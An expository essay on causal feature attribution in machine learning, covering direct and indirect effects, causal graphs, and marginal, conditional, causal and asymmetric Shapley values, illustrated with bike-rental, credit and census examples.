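# Separating direct and indirect influence in model explanations with causal graphs

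## Direct effects, indirect effects and attribution: the background

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by dividing the credit for it among the model's inputs, or features, such as an applicant's income or a patient's age. Each feature receives a number, called its attribution, so an explanation of a low credit score might include "income −12, age +2". Different methods often produce different attributions for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace much of the disagreement to mathematical assumptions that users rarely see.

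One of those assumptions concerns how the features relate to each other. Suppose a lender's model scores applicants on years of schooling and income. Schooling tends to raise income, so it can affect the score directly, if the model rewards schooling itself, and indirectly, if the model rewards the income that schooling brought. Or the model may ignore schooling, which is merely correlated with something the model does use. A single attribution value for schooling does not distinguish these cases. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, observed that most explanation methods treat features as independent. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, find that existing methods still typically score whole features, even when the user supplies the causal structure.

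The routes can also have opposite effects. Pearl (2001) retells a classic example in *Direct and Indirect Effects*. A birth-control pill may cause thrombosis (blood clots), but it also prevents pregnancy, which itself encourages thrombosis. If the two effects cancelled out across a population, the pill would look harmless on average but would still endanger a woman who was not going to become pregnant anyway.

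### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their immediate effects. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, illustrate it with a farm. The season affects how long the lawn sprinkler runs and how much rain falls, and both the sprinkler and the rain make the pavement slippery. Leaving out an arrow from season to pavement means assuming that, once the sprinkler and the rain are fixed, the season makes no further difference to the pavement. The sprinkler is a mediator, a variable on a causal path between a cause (the season) and an outcome (the slipperiness).

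*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), a survey of Robins's work on causal effects, adds the demanding condition that the graph must show every common cause of any two of its variables, including unmeasured ones. The survey also explains that a missing arrow rules out a direct effect only relative to the other variables on the graph. If we remove the sprinkler and the rain from the farm graph, for example, we have to draw a direct arrow from the season to the pavement. Two analysts who draw the same system in different detail can therefore disagree about which effects are direct.

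The arrows in a causal graph represent structural equations, each of which computes a variable from its immediate causes and a noise term that covers everything unobserved. An example is income = 2 × schooling + luck. This equation works in one direction only, since a pay rise doesn't change how many years a person spent at school. Data alone seldom reveal that direction, because "schooling causes income" and "income causes schooling" can fit the same correlations, so someone has to choose between them on other grounds.

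An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside. It replaces that variable's structural equation with a constant and leaves all the other equations alone. A farmer who fixes the sprinkler at ten minutes a day cuts it off from the season. That differs from picking out the days on which the sprinkler happened to run for ten minutes, because those days may cluster in one part of the year and bring that season's rainfall with them. In symbols, with t for season, r for rain, s for slipperiness and d for the sprinkler setting:

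p(t, r, s | d) = p(t | d) · p(r | t) · p(s | d, r)

p(t, r, s | do(d)) = p(t) · p(r | t) · p(s | d, r)

The only change is that the season keeps its ordinary distribution under the intervention. Kaddour and colleagues also give the example of a barometer on an espresso machine, which reliably indicates the pressure in the boiler, although forcing the needle to zero doesn't change that pressure.

Observing and intervening give different results in this way whenever there is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate whether or not either affects the other. Kaddour and colleagues imagine a doctor who gives expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to patients in good health. Even if the treatments work equally well, the expensive ones are associated with worse outcomes. The confounder is how ill the patient was before treatment, and comparing equally ill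 patients removes the false association.

An analyst should not hold every possible variable constant, because some may be colliders. A collider is a common effect of two variables, and holding it fixed by observation makes its causes correlate. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* describes a study of rubber workers in which sensitive eyes and lung cancer are unrelated, but both lead people to leave the job. Among those who left, learning that someone has no eye trouble makes lung cancer a more likely reason for leaving, so the two conditions correlate although neither affects the other.

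### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let X change from a reference value 0 to a new value 1. Write M(x) for the value the mediator takes when X is x, and Y(x, m) for the outcome when X is x and the mediator is m. E denotes an average over the population. The total effect is then

TE = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

This is what an ordinary randomised trial of X measures: set X, let everything downstream respond, and compare.

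For the parts, Pearl uses a drug that gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may change how well the drug works. The controlled direct effect fixes the aspirin dose at the same level m for everyone:

CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)]

There is one such effect for every dose. The natural direct effect instead leaves each patient on the dose that he or she would take without the drug:

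NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

A manufacturer who wants to know whether the drug would still work once it no longer caused headaches needs this quantity. A uniform dose would not answer the question, since patients take aspirin for other reasons too and in different amounts. The natural indirect effect does the converse. It withholds the drug and gives each patient the aspirin that he or she would have taken under treatment:

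NIE = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

Robins and Greenland introduced the natural direct effect in 1992 under the name "pure direct effect". Pearl adopted their definition in 2001, renamed it, and extended the idea to effects along any chosen set of paths. The controlled direct effect has no indirect counterpart. Fixing a mediator blocks the path through it, but a direct arrow has no variable on it that could be fixed to block it.

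In linear systems all this is simple. Return to the lender, and let X be years of schooling, M income in some convenient unit, and f the model's score:

M = 2X and f = 3X + 4M

One more year of schooling adds 3 points directly. It also adds 2 units of income, each of which adds 4 points, so the indirect effect is 8 points and the total effect is 11. The controlled direct effect is 3 at every level of income, and the natural direct effect is also 3.

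In medicine, natural effects are hard to pin down, because Y(1, M(0)) mixes two situations that no patient is ever in together: treated, but with the aspirin dose of the untreated. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, point out that the usual way round this rests on an assumption linking the two situations, which randomisation cannot enforce and no data can falsify. Explaining a model is easier in this respect. The outcome is now the output of a program, and anyone can enter X = 1 together with any mediator value and look at the result. If X and M are the only inputs, the two natural effects become

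NDE = Σₘ [f(1, m) − f(0, m)] · P(M = m | do(X = 0))

NIE = Σₘ f(0, m) · [P(M = m | do(X = 1)) − P(M = m | do(X = 0))]

The natural direct effect is thus an average of controlled direct effects, weighted by how common each mediator value is at the reference level. We can compute every value of f by running the program. Only the mediator's behaviour has to come from knowledge of the world, and confounders and arrows missing from the graph matter as much there as in any other causal analysis.

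### When the parts do not add up

In the linear example, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect (3 + 8 = 11). Pearl's drug case shows that they don't always. In it, a patient takes aspirin only if treated, and the drug works only with aspirin. Treatment cures this patient, so the total effect is one recovery. The natural direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing when aspirin is held at its untreated level, which is none. The natural indirect effect is also zero if aspirin cannot cure the patient on its own.

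A small calculation shows where the effect went. Let f = X × M, with M(0) = 1 and M(1) = 3.

- Total effect: 1 × 3 − 0 × 1 = 3
- Natural direct effect: 1 × 1 − 0 × 1 = 1
- Natural indirect effect: 0 × 3 − 0 × 1 = 0

The natural direct and indirect effects add up to two units less than the total effect. Those two units arise only when X and M both change, and each natural effect changes one while the other stays at its reference value.

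Pearl's remedy is to run the indirect effect backwards. Start from X = 1 and M = 3, keep X at 1, and return the mediator to the value it has when X is 0. The output goes from 3 to 1, a reversed indirect effect of −2. Subtract this from the natural direct effect, and 1 − (−2) = 3. The identity holds in general:

TE(0 → 1) = NDE(0 → 1) − NIE(1 → 0)

Written out, the right-hand side is [Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))] − [Y(1, M(0)) − Y(1, M(1))], averaged over the population. The Y(1, M(0)) terms cancel, leaving the total effect. In a linear model, the indirect effect of the backward step is the negative of the indirect effect of the forward step, so the forward direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect.

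The identity restores the sum by counting the two missing units as indirect. One can equally well subtract the reversed direct effect from the natural indirect effect. With the mediator at 3, taking X from 1 back to 0 changes the output by −3, so the total is 0 − (−3) = 3 and the whole effect counts as direct. The function X × M gives no reason to prefer either division. The choice is also easy to miss because the definition of "natural direct effect" varies. Cinelli and colleagues hold the mediator at its new level instead of its old one, so that their direct and indirect effects always sum to the total. In this example, their natural direct effect is 3, while Pearl's is 1. When a model has interactions, a reported "direct effect" is hard to interpret without knowing the level at which the mediator was held.

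### Explaining with concepts

So far X has been something with a name, but the features of an image classifier are pixels, and people learn very little from an attribution of 0.02 to one pixel. Concept-based explanation replaces features with concepts, which are properties that people can name, such as "striped" or "has a green back".

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) gave an influential version of the idea in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, they collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and record the network's internal activations on both. They train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations and take the direction perpendicular to its boundary as the network's direction for "striped". They then calculate the share of zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction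 would raise the zebra score. Since random pictures also yield a direction, they repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose results are inconsistent.

This measures sensitivity inside the network. It does not establish whether putting stripes on an animal would change the prediction, because the direction may also reflect whatever tends to accompany the concept in the example pictures. For example, when Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to the concept "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the CEOs in the example pictures wore suits, which are not part of what makes someone a chief executive.

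Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, say that a causal answer requires more than the model being explained. It also requires a causal model of how the concepts affect one another and a mapping from concepts to pixels, so that an intervention on a concept yields a changed picture for the model to classify. Both are hard to obtain. Canizales (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, judges that existing methods either establish no causal connection between concepts and predictions or can handle only one concept at a time. Concept bottleneck models build the concepts into the model by predicting them before the label, but this does not remove the confounding by itself.

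### Sharing credit among several features

Direct and indirect effects describe one cause at a time, while an attribution has to cover all the features at once. Its scores usually have to sum to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, commonly the average prediction. When features interact, some of that difference belongs to no single feature, as with the two missing units.

The most common rule for dividing it comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing the gains of cooperation among players. Here the players are features. Let v(S) be the expected prediction when only the features in the set S are known. Reveal the features one after another, and credit each with the change in v at the moment it appears. The credit depends on the order, so average over all orders. For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

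φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of features in S, and the factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before i.

Suppose the lender's average score is 50. For one applicant, the expected score is 56 when only schooling is known and 60 when only income is known, and the actual score, with both known, is 74. The two features can be added in two orders, each with weight one half. Schooling adds 6 if it comes first (56 − 50) and 14 if it comes second (74 − 60), so its Shapley value is 10. Income adds 10 if it comes first and 18 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 14. The two values sum to 24, the difference between the applicant's score and the average.

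As Heskes and colleagues recount, this is the only rule with all four of these properties. The scores add up; a feature that never changes v gets a score of zero; features that contribute identically get equal scores; and the scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the scores for each model. The exact formula takes a lot of computation because it runs over every subset of features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets.

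However, none of the four properties determines v. The figure of 56 was the expected score with schooling known and income unknown, but the program needs an income to run, so we have to supply one. We can take it from all applicants, from applicants with similar schooling, or from a causal graph, and this choice can change every number that follows.

### Two questions about a prediction

The right way to fill the gap depends on what the explanation is for. It can describe what the software does with the numbers it receives, or how changing something outside the computer would change the prediction.

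Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make the difference precise by giving each feature two variables, one for the applicant's true property and one for the value that goes into the algorithm. The two are normally equal, but intervening on the schooling input doesn't change the income input, whatever effect schooling has on income in life. Answering the program question requires only the causal knowledge that inputs cause outputs, and in the linear example the answer is 3 points per year of schooling. The answer to the world question is 11, because a person who had studied a year longer would also have a higher income. Inspecting the software is enough to confirm the 3, but the 11 also depends on the assumption about schooling and pay that M = 2X, which has to be defended with evidence from outside the software.

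Both questions are about the model's prediction. Whether another year of schooling would make the applicant more likely to repay is a separate question that people easily confuse with them. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) documents this confusion in applied research, where statements about how a model maps features to predicted outcomes become claims about the outcomes themselves. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) lists as a distinct error an explanation that describes the model's own causal workings correctly but wrongly implies that the world works the same way. *FADO* (2026) targets real outcomes directly by training a neural network on simulated datasets to estimate how much manipulating each feature would change the outcome. Its examples include five small causal systems in which ranking features by this effect can give a different order from ranking them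 by usefulness for prediction.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tested how much the purpose of an explanation matters for Shapley values. They compared scores that break the correlations between known and unknown features with scores that follow them. On a large set of peer-to-peer loans, they ranked each applicant's features by each type of score, then reset up to ten of the top features to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the ranking used the scores that break correlations. In a second test, they used gene-expression data from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The scores that follow correlations identified more of those 40 genes.

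They conclude that the choice depends on the application, which seems right, though neither experiment addresses the world question. The loan test changes one entry on a form while holding the others fixed. This is an intervention on inputs, so the test favours scores designed for the program question. The gene test favours scores that spread credit over genes that vary together, which helps when a sparse model has picked one gene from a correlated group and ignored the rest. But correlation has no direction, so a gene can receive credit without influencing anything. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) still groups causal methods with correlation-following methods as attempts to stay true to the data, although the two differ in how they treat a feature that varies with others without influencing them.

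## Bike rentals: sharing credit between season and temperature

People in Washington, D.C., rent more bicycles in summer than in winter. Warm weather is one reason, and the season largely determines the temperature. When a model predicts rentals from both season and temperature, it is therefore unclear how much of a low January prediction an explanation should attribute to the cold and how much to the time of year.

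Heskes and colleagues trained XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, to predict the city's daily rental counts for 2011 and 2012. The model used seven features: the number of days since January 2011, two variables for the time of year, the temperature, the "feels like" temperature, the wind speed and the humidity. The more important of the two time-of-year variables, *cosyear*, rises from −1 on 1 January to +1 on 1 July, so it roughly measures how close the date is to midsummer.

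### Four kinds of Shapley value

A Shapley value rests on v, the expected prediction when only some features are known, and the model still needs values for the others. Let k stand for the known values of the features K, and U for the unknown features. Then v = E[f(k, U)], and there are three obvious distributions from which to draw U:

- Marginal: P(U)
- Conditional: P(U | K = k)
- Causal: P(U | do(K = k))

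Suppose we know the date is mid-January but don't know the temperature. The marginal method runs the model on a January date with temperatures from the whole year, including July. The conditional method uses January temperatures. The causal method does too, because changing the date to January would also change the temperature.

The conditional and causal methods differ when the temperature is known and the date is not. Given a freezing temperature, the conditional method draws mostly winter dates, because observing the cold makes those dates more likely. The causal method treats the temperature as if it had been set to freezing, which would not change the date, so it draws dates from the whole year.

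Frye, Rowat and Feige (2020), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, change the orders instead. They draw the unknown features conditionally but average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects, so season always comes before temperature. This gives up equal credit for features that contribute identically, one of the four properties that together uniquely define the Shapley value. Frye and colleagues think this property is sometimes unwelcome. If one feature completely determines another, the two carry the same information, and equal credit hides which one is the source. They also describe the reverse ordering, which favours immediate causes and can help test for discrimination.

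### Direct and indirect parts

The causal version allows a further step. Take one order, and suppose the features with values k are already set. Now set one more feature X to its value x, and let U stand for the features that remain. Heskes and colleagues split the resulting change in v as follows:

Total = E[f(k, x, U) | do(k, x)] − E[f(k, X, U) | do(k)]

Direct = E[f(k, x, U) | do(k)] − E[f(k, X, U) | do(k)]

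Indirect = E[f(k, x, U) | do(k, x)] − E[f(k, x, U) | do(k)]

The direct part measures the effect of setting the feature to x in the model while the remaining features keep their earlier distribution. The indirect part measures the effect of then letting the remaining features respond to x. The term E[f(k, x, U) | do(k)] appears in both parts with opposite signs, so it cancels and the parts always add up to the total. Averaging each part over the feature orders gives every feature a direct and an indirect Shapley value.

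The indirect part starts from the new value x, so it includes any effect that needs both x and a change in the other features. For the function X × M in the background section, the natural effects left two units unaccounted for. This split assigns 1 unit to the direct part and 2 to the indirect part.

Heskes and colleagues illustrate the split with a model of two features, the season x1 and the temperature x2, both measured as deviations from their averages. The model uses only the temperature, f = βx2, and the season shifts the expected temperature, E[X2 | x1] = αx1. If α = 0.5, β = 2, x1 = 4 and x2 = 3, the expected temperature for the season is 2, the actual temperature is 3, and the prediction is 6 above the average.

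- Season first. Setting the season to 4 raises the expected temperature to 2 and the expected prediction to 4. The whole 4 is indirect, since the model never reads the season. Setting the temperature then raises the prediction from 4 to 6, a direct contribution of 2.
- Temperature first. Setting the temperature to 3 raises the prediction from 0 to 6, all of it direct. Setting the season afterwards adds nothing.

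Averaged over the two orders, the season gets 2, all indirect, and the temperature gets 4, all direct. Asymmetric values use only the first of these orders, which gives the season 4 and the temperature 2. Marginal values never contain an indirect part. They draw temperatures from the whole year, so the season changes nothing in either order and gets 0, while the temperature gets 6.

Heskes and colleagues' description of causal Shapley values as explaining a feature's total effect needs a qualification, because total effects can sum to more than there is to share. Here the season's total effect is 4 and the temperature's is 6. They sum to 10, but there are only 6 points to share, because the 4 points that run from season through temperature to the prediction count towards both. Any attribution that has to add up to 6 must therefore remove 4 points from the combined total effects. Credits of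 (2, 4) for season and temperature take two from each, (4, 2) takes all four from the temperature, and (0, 6) takes all four from the season.

### The same data under four causal structures

Heskes and colleagues consider four possible reasons for the relation E[X2 | x1] = 0.5 × x1. All four produce the same distribution of features, so we can't determine from the relation alone which one is correct.

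In the chain, x1 causes x2, just as season causes temperature. In the fork, x2 causes x1. For example, a model might predict hotel occupancy from the season (x2) and ignore the temperature (x1). In the confounder case, neither causes the other. In a model that predicts hours of sleep, for example, obesity (x1) and sleep apnoea (x2) might both stem from a genetic predisposition. In the cycle, obesity and sleep apnoea each make the other worse.

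Bucur, in *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, a set of slides by one of the co-authors, lists which pattern of credit each method produces. With the numbers above, the credits to (x1, x2) are:

| Method | Chain | Fork | Confounder | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (0, 6) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) |
| Conditional | (2, 4) | (2, 4) | (2, 4) | (2, 4) |
| Asymmetric conditional | (4, 2) | (0, 6) | (2, 4) | (2, 4) |
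| Causal | (2, 4) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) | (2, 4) |
| Asymmetric causal | (4, 2) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) | (2, 4) |

Neither row changes with the causal structure, because marginal values ignore the dependence between the features and conditional values use only the dependence, not what causes it. In the fork, conditional values give x1 a credit of 2, even though changing x1 would change neither x2 nor the prediction.

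Ordering the features fixes the attribution in the fork, because the cause, x2, now goes first and receives all 6 points. It doesn't fix the confounder case, where neither feature precedes the other. There, the method of Frye and colleagues uses both orders with conditional draws, and again gives 2 points to x1 for an influence it doesn't have. Causal values avoid this error because setting x1 leaves x2 at its usual distribution.

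### Two days at 13 degrees

Suppose the temperature in the small model is again 3, but on a winter day with x1 = −4, when the expected temperature is −2. The prediction is still 6, and the marginal values are still (0, 6). The causal values are (−2, 8). The season lowers the prediction, but the temperature is well above the seasonal norm, and its positive contribution outweighs the season's negative one.

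In the bike data, the temperature was 13 degrees Celsius on 10 October 2012 (9 October in Bucur's figure) and 13.27 degrees on 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals, respectively. Both the temperature and the prediction were low for October and high for December. Marginal values are nearly the same for the two days and attribute the predictions almost entirely to temperature. Asymmetric values put most of the weight on *cosyear*. Symmetric causal values divide the credit between the two features, in different proportions on each day. The rest of the test data follow the same pattern, since causal values have a much wider range than marginal values for *cosyear* and a much narrower range for temperature.

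Heskes and colleagues defend the causal version with norm theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller propose that people explain an event by contrasting it with a more normal alternative. Thirteen degrees is unremarkable for the year as a whole but unusual for December. Marginal values use the whole year as the norm for both days, which Heskes and colleagues call simplistic.

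This is a good argument for comparing a December temperature with other December temperatures, but not for the even split, since asymmetric values make the same comparison. The psychology that Heskes and colleagues cite supports both approaches. One tradition holds that people judge causes by imagining several scenarios, which resembles averaging over orders, and another holds that people mostly credit or blame the first cause in a sequence of events. Heskes and colleagues conclude that the choice may depend on the context, and lean towards asymmetric values where there is a clear order in time.

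### Working from a rough causal order

Nobody has a complete causal graph of Washington's weather. Wind, humidity, temperature and how warm it feels are all related, but Heskes and colleagues admit they do not know how. They therefore use a causal chain graph, which requires much less causal knowledge. The user sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and specifies whether the features in each group are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they act on one another.

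These answers are enough to draw the unknown features. The program goes through the groups in order. If Ug and kg are the unknown and known members of a group, it draws Ug from

- P(Ug | earlier groups), if a hidden common cause links the members
- P(Ug | earlier groups, kg), if the members act on one another

In the first case, setting one member would not change the others, so the draw ignores the value that was set. In the second case, setting one member would change the others, and the observed correlations are used to estimate by how much.

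For the bikes, the order was the time trend, then the two season variables with a hidden common cause, then the four weather variables acting on one another. Heskes and colleagues approximated all the distributions with a multivariate Gaussian, or bell curve, fitted to the training data. The approximation matters because, with exact distributions, the trend would take over part of the season variables' credit. The number of days since January 2011 fixes the date, so setting the trend would also set both season variables. A Gaussian captures only straight-line relationships and misses most of the one between trend and season, since the season rises and falls while the trend only rises.

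Causal values reduce to marginal values if the chain graph puts all the features in one group with a hidden common cause, and to conditional values if the features in that group act on one another instead. An analyst who uses marginal or conditional values therefore gets the same numbers as someone who has made the corresponding causal assumption, whether or not the analyst meant to make it.

The format can be a poor fit. Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, explained a neural network that moves a robot arm to turn a lever to a target angle. When the arm was pushing the lever, causal values gave more credit to the joint angles, while marginal values gave more to the distances between gripper and lever, which the joints help to determine. The target angle is picked at random and neither affects nor depends on the other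 features, but the format still required placing it in the order. Remman and colleagues put it first and trusted that its estimated influence on the rest would be near zero. They also had to let the joints influence the gripper, because the format cannot express two features that affect a third but not each other. *Causal SHAP* (2025) avoids the hand-made order by learning the graph from data, which has its own difficulties.

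### The case for ignoring the world outside the program

Janzing and colleagues also reason with interventions and arrive at marginal values. For them an intervention changes only what someone types into the program, and typing in a January date does not cool the number in the temperature field. If the analyst sets the inputs K to k, the other inputs keep their ordinary joint distribution, so

E[f | do(K = k)] = E[f(k, U)], with U drawn from P(U)

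This is the marginal value function. It is also why much software labels marginal values "interventional", which readers can easily confuse with the causal values of Heskes and colleagues. Both methods use the do-operator, but marginal values apply it to the model's inputs, while causal values apply it to the real-world variables those inputs describe.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, the software that made Shapley values popular in machine learning, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They defined its scores with conditional draws, which are hard to compute, and used marginal draws as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the scores should be defined with marginal draws, and they wrote partly to stop others from "improving" the software by approximating the conditional definition more closely. The most commonly used packages compute the marginal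 version, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026).

Their central example has two inputs that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and always agree. The program returns the first, f = x1, and never uses the second. The average output is 1/2, and the prediction to explain is the one for x1 = x2 = 1. Under conditional draws, learning either input reveals the other, so v rises to 1 after the first input is known. The input x2 therefore adds 1/2 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1/4. Under marginal draws, x2 adds nothing in either order, and x1 gets the full 1/2.

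The rule that a feature gets no credit if it contributes nothing applies to v, not f, as Janzing and colleagues explain. Under conditional draws, x2 changes v even though the program would return the same output without it, so giving x2 credit only appears to break the rule.

They also run experiments with linear models, on simulated data and on smartphone measurements of people's movements. They define a feature's true attribution as its coefficient times its distance from its average. Marginal values compute exactly this in a linear model, so they come much closer to the true attribution than conditional values do. The experiments therefore confirm that the software works, but they can't settle which quantity people should want.

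Heskes and colleagues reply that marginal values leave out root causes. If a model predicts a disease from its symptoms, marginal values would give no credit to a genetic marker that acts on the disease only through those symptoms. For f = x1, their method assigns credit according to why the two inputs agree. Suppose x2 is a light switch and x1 records whether the lamp is on. Turning on the switch lights the lamp and changes the output, so symmetric causal values give each input 1/4, and asymmetric values give the switch the full 1/2. If instead x1 causes x2, or a third thing causes both, changing x2 would not change the output, so causal values give x2 no credit, as Janzing and colleagues say they should.

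Janzing and colleagues answer the background section's question about the program. An auditor checking whether a lender's software uses a forbidden field should not accept a score of 1/4 for a field the software never uses. Marginal values give such a field no credit, and they also need no causal graph. But in the switch example, they give the wrong answer to the question about the world. Conditional values answer neither question in this example, because they credit x2 with 1/4 whatever the causal structure. They measure how much learning x2 tells us about the prediction, which is reasonable to want to know, but they don't measure the effect of changing anything.

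### Inputs that never occur

Marginal values have a weakness even as an account of the program, because computing them requires running the model on combinations of feature values that no real case contains. Frye and colleagues mention a census record with the marital status "never married" and the family relationship "husband". The training data contain nothing like it, so the model's output for it may be arbitrary. Sarpong and Commey recount that Aas, Jullum and Løland objected to marginal values for this reason in work on risk management, where they found that strongly correlated features could receive implausibly large scores. *shapr* (2025), a paper on a software package for conditional values, makes the same argument.

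How much this objection matters depends on the user's purpose. A user may want to know how software handles absurd inputs when testing it for robustness, but probably not when explaining an ordinary loan decision.

Symmetric causal values also have this problem. Whenever the temperature comes before the season in an ordering, the method fixes a freezing temperature and draws dates from the whole year, including July. Sun and colleagues object that fixing the temperature while leaving the season open is not a coherent intervention, because the season partly determined the temperature. Asymmetric values avoid this step in a simple chain because they always place causes before effects.

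### The price of a fixed order

Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and computed how much of its accuracy each feature accounts for. The only causal order they specified was that age, sex, race and native country precede all the other features, such as marital status and occupation. Sex has a fairly small symmetric Shapley value but the largest asymmetric value of any feature, about 3 percentage points of the model's 85 per cent accuracy. Its asymmetric value is larger because sex predicts a good deal about the later features, which the model uses.

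The exclusive-or (XOR) function, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1, shows the drawback. If the inputs are independent and 0 and 1 are equally likely, the average output is 1/2, and it stays at 1/2 when only one input is known. When the output is 1, the second input revealed gets credit for the whole increase of 1/2. Averaging over both orders gives each input 1/4.

Adding an arrow from x1 to x2 with a strength of zero leaves the data and the program unchanged, but asymmetric values then allow only one order, so the credits jump from 1/4 and 1/4 to 0 and 1/2. Symmetric causal values stay at 1/4 each and change only gradually if the arrow gains strength. Heskes and colleagues found the same jump in small neural networks trained on simulated XOR data. The robot's target angle was therefore fairly safe with symmetric values, where a superfluous arrow does little harm,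 but such an arrow could have moved a good deal of credit with asymmetric values.

*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026), which recommends asymmetric values for genetic data, states that the order in which features are added makes no difference to marginal values. This is correct for a linear model, because each feature adds the same amount whenever it is added. XOR is a counterexample. Its inputs are independent, so marginal and conditional draws are the same, but imposing an order still changes how the credit is divided between them.

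Sun and colleagues criticise both versions. In their example, X1 is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, X2 is X1 plus an independent draw from the same distribution, and the output is the larger of the two. They explain the case x1 = 1, x2 = 2, starting from an output of 0. If x1 comes first, it adds 3/2 and x2 adds 1/2. If x2 comes first, it adds 2 and x1 adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives symmetric causal values of 3/4 for x1 and 5/4 for x2, which they call misleading because x2 gets credit for what it inherited from x1. Their own method, which credits the links of the graph, gives 3/2 for x1 and 1/2 for x2.

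Asymmetric values would also give 3/2 and 1/2 here, so the example does not favour links over a fixed order. The result also depends on starting from an output of 0. Starting from the average output, which is 1, asymmetric values credit each feature with 1/2. I think the example reflects a preference for root causes and gives little reason to adopt it. The objection to a fixed order is stronger, because a cause that always goes first gets no credit for what it achieves together with its effects. Under XOR, for example, x1 gets 0 even though the output depends equally on both inputs.

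### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly chooses between marginal and conditional Shapley values according to the question being asked. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) accepts that marginal values are suited to questions about intervening on the prediction function, and uses conditional values to identify which features carry information about the prediction. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeats the contrast that Chen and colleagues drew between being true to the model and being true to the data. That contrast does not distinguish a chain from a fork when the model and the data are the same and only the direction of the influence differs.

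The choice also affects what a score of zero means. *Null importance* (2026) proves that a feature with no causal effect on the prediction has a causal Shapley value of zero. Its conditional value can be nonzero, as it was for x2 in the example f = x1. When the Shapley value measures predictive accuracy, a feature that is redundant given all the others can still get credit, because it is useful in combinations that lack the feature that replaces it.

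Some of the disagreement arises because the scores are used to explain different things. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) compares marginal, conditional and causal scores on a simulated example with age, education, seniority and salary, and finds the first two unreliable because they ignore the causal structure. The comparison uses the true equation for salary instead of a trained model because the aim is to explain salaries themselves, which marginal values were never meant to do.

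Model explanations can support conclusions about real outcomes under strict conditions. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) works out these conditions for a simpler score, the average change in the prediction when one input changes and the others stay fixed. This score differs from zero only for direct causes of the outcome, provided that the data include every relevant variable, no feature is an effect of the outcome, the model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly, and the data show every dependence that the causal graph implies. Few applied datasets come close to including every relevant variable, and unmeasured causes can produce false positives.

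*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that is awkward for both camps. A bank checks the credit scores of male applicants and rejects all women without checking theirs. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. Suppose that half of all applicants are men, half have good credit, and the two are independent. The bank then approves a quarter of applicants, and learning either that Alice is a woman or that her credit is bad lowers her chance of approval to zero. Because the features are independent, marginal, conditional and causal values all assign −1/8 to each.

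But nobody looked at Alice's credit score. The principle that an unread input should get zero attribution, which seemed to favour marginal values, applies only to inputs that the program ignores in every case. A bank that checked credit first and gender second would make identical decisions, so no method that uses only inputs and outputs could distinguish the two banks. Urbaniak and colleagues therefore need a model of the bank's procedure. They hold fixed the fact that Alice failed no credit check and observe that a man who had failed none would have got the loan, which singles out her gender.

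### Which explanations people find right

Heskes and colleagues appeal to human intuition throughout, and acknowledge that user studies would have to confirm that their explanations match it. In an early study, Lundberg and Lee asked online workers to divide the credit in two short stories, one about symptoms of sickness and one about three men who earn money according to the best score among them. The answers agreed much better with SHAP than with two rival methods. But one man's score does not influence another's, so the stories could not show how people divide credit in the case that concerns Heskes and colleagues, where a cause acts through another feature.

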